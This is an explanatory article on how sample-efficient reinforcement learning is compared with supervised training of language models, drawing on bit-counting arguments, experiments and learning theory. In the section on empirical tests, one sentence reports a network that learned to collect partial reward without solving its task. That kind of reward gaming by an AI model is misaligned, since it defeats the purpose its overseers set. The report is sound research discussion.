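# Sample efficiency of reinforcement learning compared with supervised learning on human-generated data

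## What counts as a sample, and how the two kinds of training differ

Machine learning is a way of making programs without writing down the rules. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program, its weights, until the program does well on data. In supervised learning, the data are examples paired with right outputs that people usually supplied, such as the label on a photograph, the English translation of a French sentence, or the next word of an essay. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts without a right output to copy, a scoring rule gives the result a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

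Sample efficiency means how few samples a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, where a sample is one unit of training experience. Murphy (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the standard complaint that many RL methods may have to interact with their environment many times before they find a good way to behave. This now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because RL has become central to improving them on complex reasoning, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Much of the skill of the most capable models comes from RL. Supervised training relies on human-written text, which is finite.

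A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token of a very large body of mostly human-written text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on a smaller set of chosen outputs, such as good answers to questions. RL usually comes last. The technical report *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes such a pipeline for a model that operates a computer through its command line. Its developers fine-tune in two stages, on more than 240 billion and then more than 50 billion tokens, to prepare the model for RL on tasks with a checkable result.

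### One sum, two training steps

In this example, a half-trained model receives the prompt "17 + 25 =", and we assume the answer is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.25 to 42, 0.50 to 32 (the result of forgetting to carry), and 0.25 to all other tokens combined. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation that follows is standard.

In supervised training, a person has written "42" as the next token, so the example supplies the correct answer whatever the model would have written. The training procedure measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, −ln 0.25 or about 1.39, and changes the weights to reduce this error. In effect, it pushes on the model's score for each token, by +0.75 for 42 (one minus its probability), −0.50 for 32, and −0.25 shared among the rest.

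In RL the model samples answers from its own probabilities, so it never sees "42" unless it produces it. Suppose it samples eight answers and gets 42 twice, 32 four times and other numbers twice. A checker gives reward 1 to each 42 and 0 to everything else. Policy-gradient RL, the kind generally used for language models, makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. A common version subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Averaged over the eight attempts, the weight in the update is about +0.19 for 42, −0.13 for 32 and −0.06 for the other numbers combined.

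Those are the supervised pushes divided by four, because for a one-token answer the expected policy-gradient push equals the supervised push multiplied by the pass rate. The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, here one in four. In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the same relation in reverse, describing SFT as RL with a reward that is zero unless the attempt matches the human answer exactly, in which case it is one divided by the model's probability of producing that answer. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, more than 99% of batches of eight attempts would contain no success. Every reward in such a batch would equal the average, so the weights would not change.

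Longer answers bring in another difference. Let the human solution read "7 + 5 = 12. Carry 1. 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Answer: 42", which makes twenty tokens if every number, word and sign counts as one. Supervised training makes twenty corrections, one for each token. An RL attempt typically gets one reward for the whole. If an attempt starts with "7 + 5 = 12", forgets to carry and ends in 32, the low reward pushes down every token in it, including the correct opening. The opening recovers only over many attempts, because successful ones contain it too. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) sets the two rules side by side. In simplified form, with both averaged over many problems:

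```
supervised loss = − Σ log P(token | problem, earlier tokens)
    (tokens come from the human answer)

policy-gradient update = Σ reward × gradient of log P(token | problem, earlier tokens)
    (tokens come from the model's own answer)
```

RL can benefit from training on the model's own answers because they contain the mistakes it actually makes, such as the missing carry. The human solution never shows what to do after such a mistake. Jiang and colleagues count this as a known weakness of SFT, since the model's errors can compound once it drifts into situations that the demonstrations do not cover.

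### The terms of RL

RL's vocabulary comes from games and robotics. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action. The environment is whatever responds to that action, such as a video game, a road, or a program that checks sums. In one environment step, the system observes, acts, and receives a reward and a new observation. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. In a lecture course on RL for language models, Lambert applies these terms to text, with the prompt plus everything written so far as the observation, the next token as the action, and one prompt with its completion as the episode.

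Data are on-policy when the current policy produced them, and off-policy when they came from anything else, such as an older version of the policy, another system, or a person. Pretraining and SFT are off-policy because the text exists beforehand. An off-policy method can reuse old episodes, while a strictly on-policy method has to keep generating new ones, so the distinction affects how many new samples a method needs. Game-playing systems have long learned from large stores of old play. According to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), RL on language models works poorly with data from older versions of the policy, and even small numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can make a run collapse.

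The RL step on 17 + 25 was model-free: it adjusted the policy directly from rewards. Model-based RL also learns to predict what each action leads to, and uses the predictions to plan or to practise. ("Model" here means a model of the environment. A language model can perfectly well undergo model-free RL.)

Distillation trains one model to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, or of the same model given more information. It is a form of supervised learning, but the examples may come from a model trained with RL, as when a model that learned sums by trial and error writes out solutions for a second model to copy. Supervised learning therefore does not always use human-generated data. In-context learning improves a model's performance on a task through material in the prompt, without changing the weights. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* observes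 that a leading model will often learn a new notation from a single example. That is one sample if we exclude the trillions of pretraining tokens that made it possible.

### The unit decides the ranking

How the two training steps on 17 + 25 compare depends heavily on what one counts. The counts in the table hold for the twenty-token human solution and eight attempts of twenty tokens each.

| Unit | Supervised step | RL step |
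|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1 | 1 |
| Human labels | 1 worked solution | 1 final answer |
| Tokens trained on | 20 | 160 |
| Episodes | 0 | 8 |
| Environment steps | 0 | 160, or 8 if a whole answer is one action |
| Hours of real experience | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters for a robot arm or a car, which cannot practise faster than real time except in a simulator. The row above it depends on what counts as a step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, points out that many programs for training language models treat an entire completion as a single action. The same run may therefore have thousands of steps or millions, depending on whether completions or tokens are counted.

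Published sample counts also depend on what is counted. A standard test on Atari video games allows 100,000 environment steps, which equals 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, because each chosen action repeats for four frames. The number of tokens can also change while the number of episodes stays the same. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) tests versions of RL that learn from only the opening part of each response, which reduces the tokens trained on but not the number of episodes. The *IQuest-Q1* developers exclude the user's instructions and the output of software tools from the fine-tuning loss, and in RL they discard the learning signal from failures that the environment caused, so they collect more samples than they learn from. A single problem can also produce many episodes. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data current models need, gives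 a figure of hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

Which method is more sample-efficient can depend on what counts as a sample. Suppose two copies of a pretrained model must each reach 80% on an arithmetic test. The first does so through SFT on 10,000 worked solutions of 200 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. The second does so through RL on 1,000 problems, with 64 attempts per problem and 500 tokens per attempt, or 32 million tokens. Counted in tokens, SFT is 16 times as sample-efficient. Counted in problems that a person had to label, RL is 10 times as sample-efficient. If a worked solution takes ten minutes to write and a bare answer takes one, RL uses a hundredth of the human time. Which method is better depends on whether tokens or people are in short supply, and no further fact about the two learners would settle it.

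In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used SFT and RL to train copies of one small model on the same mathematics problems. With one worked solution per problem, SFT did worse than RL on first-attempt accuracy, although RL used only the final answers. With the same number of problems but all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each, SFT overtook RL on a looser measure, the chance that at least one of 8 or 32 attempts is right.

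### Computation and slope

Compute efficiency means how little computation a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, and it can change independently of sample efficiency. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a case in which training on the same text up to four times lowers a model's error almost as much as training on the same total amount of text without repetition. With four passes, the computation is about the same, but the model needs only a quarter of the text. Using more computation can also improve sample efficiency. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical treatment, finds that model-based methods can often achieve the lowest sample counts possible, but they need more memory and calculation. RL on language models has a disadvantage in compute efficiency because a model has to write its attempts one token at a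 time, which takes more computation per token than reading existing text.

A scaling curve plots performance against the amount of an input, such as computation or data. Its slope measures how fast performance improves as the input grows, rather than how good performance is at any one point. Suppose that after 1,000 samples, method A has a 40% error rate and method B has an 80% error rate. Each tenfold increase in samples halves A's error rate and quarters B's, so both reach 20% at 10,000 samples. A needs about a third as many samples as B to reach 40%, but ten times as many to reach 5%. A claim that one method is more sample-efficient therefore needs to specify a target level of performance, and results from small experiments may reverse at a larger scale if the slopes differ.

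### Where training starts

The discussion so far assumed a model that could already produce 42 a quarter of the time. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce it about once in 100,000 attempts, and would almost never produce a correct twenty-token solution. Training a randomly initialised network and training a pretrained one on the same task are therefore different experiments, even with the same RL algorithm.

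Bansal and colleagues measured how the results of RL depend on the model it starts from. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to the copies. From a copy that had read only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from copies this early never improved, and the 18% excludes them. In general, the better a copy did before RL, the better it did afterwards. RL compared less well with SFT on harder, competition-style problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining. The extra supervised data made the RL more effective, but someone who looked only at the RL stage would have credited the gain to RL.

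The same dependence probably explains why RL is seen as both sample-efficient and sample-inefficient. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative essay, reports that RL can take a pretrained model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, while game-playing systems that started with random weights needed enormous amounts of play. The essay argues that RL provides little information per attempt, but that this information is precisely targeted, so RL works when the starting model needs only a small change and fails when the model has to learn language from scratch.

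Counting the samples RL uses requires deciding whether to include the pretraining data. When SFT and RL start from the same pretrained model, the pretraining is common to both and can be left out of the comparison. But a fine-tuned language model has had pretraining that an Atari player starting from random weights has not, so a large gap between those two may be due more to the pretraining than to RL.

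## How much information each kind of training receives

Much of the argument that RL is inefficient relies on counting the bits of information in each sample. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. More generally, an event that someone gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so a one-in-a-million event carries about 20 bits and a near-certain one almost none. Yann LeCun (2017), then head of AI research at Facebook, estimated on a slide that RL provides "a few bits for some samples" and supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. He put predicting parts of the input itself, such as the next frames of a video, at millions of bits per sample, but warned that these bits were unreliable. Pretraining on text also consists of predicting parts of the input.

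A later version of the argument, which readers discussed online under the title *RL is more information inefficient than you thought*, applies the count to language models and brings in computation:

```
bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample
```

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. In pretraining, every token is a sample. In RL with a single reward at the end, a sample is a whole episode, often thousands of tokens long, so RL gets far fewer samples per FLOP. The amount of information in each RL sample depends on the pass rate, which is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

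### Bits per sample

Take an answer that is one token long, and let p be the model's pass rate. The correct label carries −log₂ p bits. A right-or-wrong reward carries −log₂ p bits when the attempt succeeds and −log₂(1 − p) bits when it fails, which averages to

```
h(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
```

This average is the entropy of the reward. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has a pass rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the label carries about 16.6 bits and the reward about 0.00018 bits, because almost every attempt fails and each failure rules out only one word. The model would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing the right word at least once.

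| Pass rate | Bits from the correct label | Average bits from a right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The middle column gives the surprise of one particular label, the one to which the model gave probability p, while the right-hand column averages over success and failure. The last row therefore does not show that RL is more informative once the model is right more than half the time. A fair comparison would use averages in both columns.

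Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one token and 1% to each of ten others, and these probabilities are well calibrated. The label carries 0.15 bits if the most likely token is correct and 6.6 bits if one of the others is, which averages to 0.80 bits. If the model instead outputs the most likely token and is rewarded for being correct, the reward carries 0.47 bits on average. The other 0.33 bits identify the correct token when the most likely one is wrong. Whatever the model guesses, the label carries at least as much information on average as the reward, because anyone who has the label can work out whether the guess was correct. The two are equal only when ruling out the guess leaves a single candidate.

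RL's apparent disadvantage also depends on the scale used for the pass rate on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes up as much room as the range from 10% to 100%, so the region where a reward carries a useful fraction of a bit occupies only a narrow strip at the right. The argument for this scale is that each tenfold improvement in pass rate supposedly takes about the same amount of computation. But scaling laws for language models describe prediction error, and near the top of the range it is more natural to expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to take equal computation. A scale based on that assumption would stretch the part above 90% instead. On either scale, a model that nearly always fails receives almost no information from a right-or-wrong reward.

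### Estimates for large language models

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates both factors in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can receive per token at the start of pretraining. The figure falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it uses the preceding text well. Ord treats 3 bits as typical of most of pretraining.

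Ord bases his RL estimate on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a high-school mathematics competition. If each episode is more than 10,000 tokens long and ends with one bit of information, RL supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks lower this figure further. The evaluation organisation METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, to reach a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that 1 million written tokens would be reasonable for such a task, so training on it would supply less than one bit per million tokens. Both figures are for 2025 models, and the second is a guess about training based on a test. RL supplies so much less information per token than supervised learning that a tenfold error in the figure for either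 would not change his conclusion.

Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, assuming it has about a trillion weights, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The check is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a network can fill all thirty or so bits of each weight with knowledge. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article on fine-tuning with few weights, cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 would hold only 0.2 bits per training token. The same article estimates the surprise in typical training text at closer to 1 bit per token than 3. Some of that surprise is also unlearnable, since a model can only guess how a text such as "Bob's favourite colour is" will end.

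Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit does not guarantee that a model learns more. Graded rewards could carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is relevant to very little.

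Ord's best guess is that RL has worked so well despite the shortage of information because the skills it teaches are narrow. RL gave DeepMind's game-playing systems superhuman skill at single Atari games and at Go, but training on one Atari game usually made learning another harder. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody set out to teach, so a gain on one benchmark used to come with gains elsewhere. Ord expects this to become less true as RL takes a larger share of training. This hypothesis is separate from his estimate of how performance grows with RL computation.

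### Why an update cannot carry more

A reward with two possible values provides at most one bit of information. The same limit applies to a policy-gradient update computed from that reward, even though the update changes millions or billions of weights. John Schulman, who wrote *LoRA Without Regret* with colleagues at Thinking Machines, gives a short proof of this.

The model must learn the reward function R, which determines which answers earn reward. For the sum 17 + 25, this means learning which number the checker accepts. The update from one episode is G = S × Adv. S is the gradient of the log-probability of the attempt. It contains one number for each weight and gives the direction that would make the attempt more likely. Adv, the advantage, is a single number equal to the reward minus the average reward.

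The model drew the attempt from its own probabilities before anything graded it. Given the history of training up to that moment, S therefore carries no new information about R. The only part of the update that depends on R is the advantage. G is a calculation from S and Adv, and calculation cannot create information about something outside it, a result that information theorists call the data processing inequality. In symbols, with I for the information one quantity carries about another and H for entropy:

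```
I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | history)
                  = I(Adv; R | S, history)
                  ≤ H(Adv)
```

The middle line follows because S alone contributes no information, and the last because the information a number carries about something else cannot exceed the number's own entropy. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B, so with two values the update carries at most one bit. The bound does not depend on the length of the attempt or the size of the model. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) derives the same limit in a toy model. It compares the gradient to a long, complicated lever and the reward to the small force on it, since the gradient determines which weights move but the reward still supplies at most one bit.

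Schulman applies this to two training runs. One used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. The other, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits, or 670 kilobytes.

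The ceiling is even lower for problems with a single right answer, because the rewards for attempts at the same problem carry overlapping information. *sft v rl* shows that if K attempts end in M different answers, either one of those answers is right or none is, so the rewards have only M + 1 possible outcomes and carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. The eight attempts at 17 + 25 in the earlier example gave at most four different answers, so their rewards together carried at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The same reasoning lowers the ceiling for the MATH run, which had 32 attempts per problem, from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

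Schulman limits the proof to policy gradient methods because an RL system that learns to predict its environment can take information from everything it observes. A reward for every token could carry up to one bit per token, and distillation also supplies a signal at each token.

The estimate for demonstrations also needs correcting, because most of the bits it counts concern wording. *LoRA Without Regret* assumes that the information from supervised learning grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which makes it about 1,000 times as informative per token as RL when episodes are thousands of tokens long. *sft v rl*, following an argument by the researcher Ahmad Beirami, counts only what a successful example reveals about the task. If the model's own attempts succeed with probability α, one demonstration carries log₂(1/α) bits, regardless of its length. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a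 demonstration carries 10 bits, compared with 0.011 for an average RL attempt.

A model could also produce its own demonstrations by making attempts and keeping those that pass. It would need about 1,000 attempts for each demonstration, so the 10 bits from each one would average 0.01 bits per attempt, about as much as the reward supplies. Human demonstrations are therefore informative largely because a person has already done the searching.

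### Noise at low pass rates

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, an attempt provides 0.011 bits of information on average. A pass provides about 10 bits, while each of the many failures between passes provides only about 0.0014.

Many attempts also contribute nothing to training because every attempt in their group receives the same reward. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure, and so produces a gradient, as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. With eight attempts, this probability is 90% at a pass rate of 25% and 15% at a pass rate of 2%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model whose pass rate fell to 2% during training. At that rate, about 85% of its groups would produce no gradient.

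Groups of attempts that do contain a success are hard to learn from. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, the update reinforces only that attempt, including its irrelevant features, such as an odd turn of phrase or a mistake that happened to cancel out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyzes this formally and finds that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes, because accidental features average out across several successful attempts.

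Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, bound the signal-to-noise ratio. For N attempts at a prompt whose pass rate p is below a quarter or above three quarters, the ratio is less than 4Np(1 − p). Eight attempts at a 2% pass rate give less than 0.63, so the noise outweighs the signal. The exact bound may not hold, because a notice added to the preprint in September 2025 says that it contains an issue under investigation and that its conclusions may change. Other papers support the broader pattern that prompts with intermediate pass rates are more useful for training. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives a signal proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. In an experiment that controlled prompt difficulty, *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found that a 50% pass rate trained best, with results falling off about equally on either side.

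Hard prompts are common in practice. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a widely used mathematics dataset and had two small models attempt each one 50 times. The smaller model failed every attempt on 34% of the prompts, and the larger on 25.8%. They propose making a few attempts at each prompt, then spending the rest of the budget on prompts with both successes and failures, and report that this makes training two to six times faster. This method uses the available signal better, but the model still learns nothing from prompts it never solves.

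### Tests of the bit count

If RL supplies so few bits, a small set of trainable weights should be able to hold everything the model learns in a run. One way to test this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. At rank 1, the lowest setting, Llama-3.1-8B gets about 3 million trainable weights, compared with 8 billion weights in the original model.

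Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. In RL on MATH and on grade-school word problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. In a larger run with another model on harder problems, learning curves were nearly identical across ranks. In supervised training, low-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank, as one would expect if it were running out of capacity.

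The bit count predicts this result, but the result is only a weak test of it. At 2 bits per weight, the rank-1 matrices could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the ceiling for the MATH run, so the result would have been the same if RL had supplied ten bits per episode instead of one.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* tests much smaller updates. Morris and colleagues built a version of LoRA that trains only a few numbers and uses fixed random matrices to turn them into changes across the whole network. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights, using the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and Morris and colleagues found that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times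 as large to match RL.

The run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. By Schulman's count, those episodes could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the resulting 26-byte update holds 208 bits. The paper's explanation is that SFT cannot separate what matters in a written solution from its writer's phrasing, so it has to store both. In RL, features that affect the reward keep correlating with it over many fresh attempts, while the rest cancel out. On this account, RL can store less because it makes many attempts. The experiment measures the size of the change that learning requires, not the number of samples needed to find it.

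Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the first evaluation posed the problems and read the answers. In the same paper's experiments with harder training problems, the untrained model is listed at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another team's evaluation, and the 13-number version at 91.8%. Training still had a clear effect on harder tests, raising the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. The paper suggests that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

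Other models improve less with this method. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) applied it to Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and its smallest versions changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on either of two mathematics tests. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 raised the Llama and Mistral models' accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points, so RL could improve them, but not by training only a handful of parameters along random directions. The 13-parameter result therefore depends partly on the Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

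A much simpler experiment, in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, counts samples directly by training a small network to memorise one random number between 1 and N. Supervised training took 2 episodes regardless of N. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500, rising almost in proportion to N.

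Seven yes-or-no answers can identify one number among 100 if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. The network could only guess one number at a time, and with a 1% chance of being right, each reward carried about 0.08 bits. In this case, the low pass rate explains far more of the gap than the limit of one bit per reward does.

A third version rewarded the network for being close, which in principle supplies more information per episode. The network needed 7,004 episodes to succeed for N = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 for N = 100. The study's explanation is that the network learned to earn partial reward instead of solving the task, so the extra information reinforced the wrong behaviour. The study also ran the comparison on a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, none of them supervised, so those runs don't show how the two methods compare on language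 models.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

The main objection to this argument is that RL's information, though as scarce as the arithmetic implies, is precisely targeted. According to the speculative essay mentioned earlier, RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining could hardly do. On this view, most of the information in pretraining is noise for any one task, since predicting a token in the middle of a solution rarely determines whether the solution is right. RL optimises success directly, so nearly all of its one bit is relevant to the task.

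Training steps are a poor unit for measuring sample efficiency, because a step can contain any number of episodes. Ten steps of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run included 5,120 episodes. That is about 5 million tokens if each episode is 1,000 tokens long, and about 51 million, roughly the length of 500 novels, if each is 10,000. The same ten steps supplied at most 5,120 bits of information, about as much as a few pages of ordinary text. A large gain in ten steps would therefore be remarkable given how few bits the model received, but not given how many tokens it generated.

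Published learning curves mostly show early gains, though over longer stretches than ten steps. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that two small models made around 80% of their final improvement in the first pass through the MATH problems. That pass would contain some 80,000 episodes if it covered 10,000 problems with eight attempts at each. For *iCoder-27B* (2026), a coding model, roughly the first hundred steps produced 59% of the total gain. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), performance stayed low with 0.6 to 1.2 billion tokens of RL training, rose sharply at 2.4 billion and levelled off from 4.8 billion.

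Tens of RL steps sometimes barely improve a model. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a small language model to diagnose faults in simulated training jobs, and a program graded its answers with partial credit. Each RL step used 16 prompts with 8 attempts at each. After 15 steps, or 1,920 episodes, the average score on hard problems had risen from 0.311 to 0.314. In the full experiment, 60 steps, or 7,680 episodes, raised it from 0.309 to 0.325, while two passes of supervised training on 1,200 correct answers raised it to 0.828.

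RL after training on the demonstrations added 0.2 points on the hard problems, too little to distinguish from zero. On 95 of the 160 problems that the fine-tuned model had not mastered, its three test attempts earned identical scores, and a group with identical scores produces no update. The setting favoured SFT because the task generator supplied perfect answers. Sagtani and Garg also used one three-billion-parameter model, a low learning rate and a single training run, so longer or larger runs could well do better.

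The claim about relevance is better supported than the claim about speed. The 13-number result fits it well, since 208 bits were enough to produce a sizeable improvement in a model that had already learned the mathematics. Another argument for it is weaker. The essay notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than policy-gradient RL, even though it supplies a signal on every token, and concludes that the objective must matter more than the quantity of information. But this result is unsurprising if we count only bits about the task. The model generated those attempts itself, so their tokens contain nothing new about the task except that the attempts passed, and discarding the failed attempts also discards the information in their rewards.

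*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also provides evidence against attributing sample efficiency to the objective alone. It trained a small LoRA addition to the original model to match the token probabilities of a version that others had already improved with RL. With 100 randomly chosen training problems, the addition reproduced the improved model's accuracy on MATH and GSM8K test problems in all four pairs of models tested. The improvement first came from RL on the model's own attempts, but a supervised objective with a richer signal could transfer it using very few problems.

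## What theorems say about the number of samples needed

Counting bits shows how much a learner could get from a sample, but not how many samples it needs. Learning theory addresses this with two kinds of theorem. An upper bound guarantees that a particular method reaches a stated accuracy within a certain number of samples on every problem in some class. A lower bound shows that, for any method, some problem in the class requires at least a certain number of samples. Both describe the worst case, so they can greatly overstate how many samples a particular problem needs.

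### A lock with 20 choices

If a lock opens only after the right sequence of 20 left-or-right choices, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. An episode is one try at all 20 choices, with a reward of 1 for the right sequence and 0 for any other. A learner that chooses at random needs about a million episodes on average to open the lock, and about three million for a 95% chance of opening it. Never repeating a sequence halves the average, and no method can do better, because each failure rules out only one sequence. Someone who watches one successful opening knows all 20 choices.

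If the reward stays the same but a light goes out at the first wrong choice, the learner can see where a failed episode went wrong and, since there are only two options, what the right choice was. It can then repeat the choices it knows and experiment at the first one it doesn't know. Each failed episode settles at least one choice, so the learner needs 11 episodes on average and never more than 21.

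The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock of this kind to show why exploration needs direction. With H choices, uniformly random play takes on the order of 2^H episodes, even when the learner can see the light. Optimistic methods need a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H. An optimistic learner adds a bonus to its estimate of each action's value, then acts as if the increased estimates were true. The bonus is larger for actions it has tried less often, which in the lock leads it to the first untested choice.

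Simpler methods miss this. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock back to Koenig and Simmons, explains that these estimates start at zero and stay there until the learner happens to reach the reward. Until then, the learner has no reason to prefer either option and takes each half the time, as *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Policy-gradient training on the reward alone also learns nothing before the first success, with or without the light.

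### Bounds for small environments

In a small finite environment, a learner can keep a table with an entry for every situation, and theorists know the worst-case sample need almost exactly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that finds a near-optimal policy within about

```
S × A × H³ / ε²   episodes
```

and this matches the known lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, meaning the situations the environment can be in. A is the number of actions and H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. ε is the permitted gap between the learned policy's average total reward and the best possible one. The formula assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an environment that may respond differently at step 3 than at step 4. The 1/ε² comes from estimating averages, where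 halving the error takes four times as many samples. A simulator that lets the learner start from any state would not improve the formula.

The lock with the light has two states ("right so far" and "already wrong"), two actions and 20 steps. For ε = 0.5, the formula gives 128,000 episodes, but 21 are enough.

Much of that excess comes from the H³, and two of its three factors of H come from the scale of the reward. If every step can earn 1, the total can reach H, and an error of ε on a scale of H is an error of ε/H on a scale of 1. Because the formula divides by the square of the error, this rescaling accounts for H². The remaining factor comes from letting the environment change at every step, which leaves H separate tables to learn. The lock's total reward is at most 1, so its main term shrinks to SAH/ε², or 320. The rest of the excess arises because the formula also covers environments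 with random outcomes, whereas the lock always responds in the same way, so one test of each choice is enough.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, remove the last factor as well. They assume that the total reward never exceeds 1 and that the environment follows the same rules at every step. Their method then needs about SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, a number that depends on the horizon only logarithmically. They compare this with the contextual bandit, a problem with one decision per episode, such as choosing which advertisement to show a visitor, which already needs SA/ε² episodes. When ε is small enough, learning to make a thousand decisions in a row therefore takes hardly more episodes than learning to make one, although each episode is a thousand times as long.

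### Linear features

Tables don't work when the states are chess positions or pages of text, because S is so large that the learner will rarely meet the same state twice. The learner has to generalise from features, which are numbers that describe a state or an action. Linear regression, the simplest supervised method of this kind, predicts each label as a weighted sum of d features. A set of d linearly independent examples determines the weights if the labels have no noise. When labels are noisy, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d, however many possible inputs there are.

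Good features do not guarantee the same for RL. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) starts from a tree in which each step branches left or right and one final position holds the reward. The learner knows the whole tree except where the reward is. Each position has a random direction in d-dimensional space as its features. In high dimensions, exponentially many random directions can be nearly at right angles to each other. At each level, take the features of the position on the winning path as the weights of a linear predictor. It gives about 1 for that position and about 0 for all others. These are the correct values to within a small error, so a good linear predictor exists.

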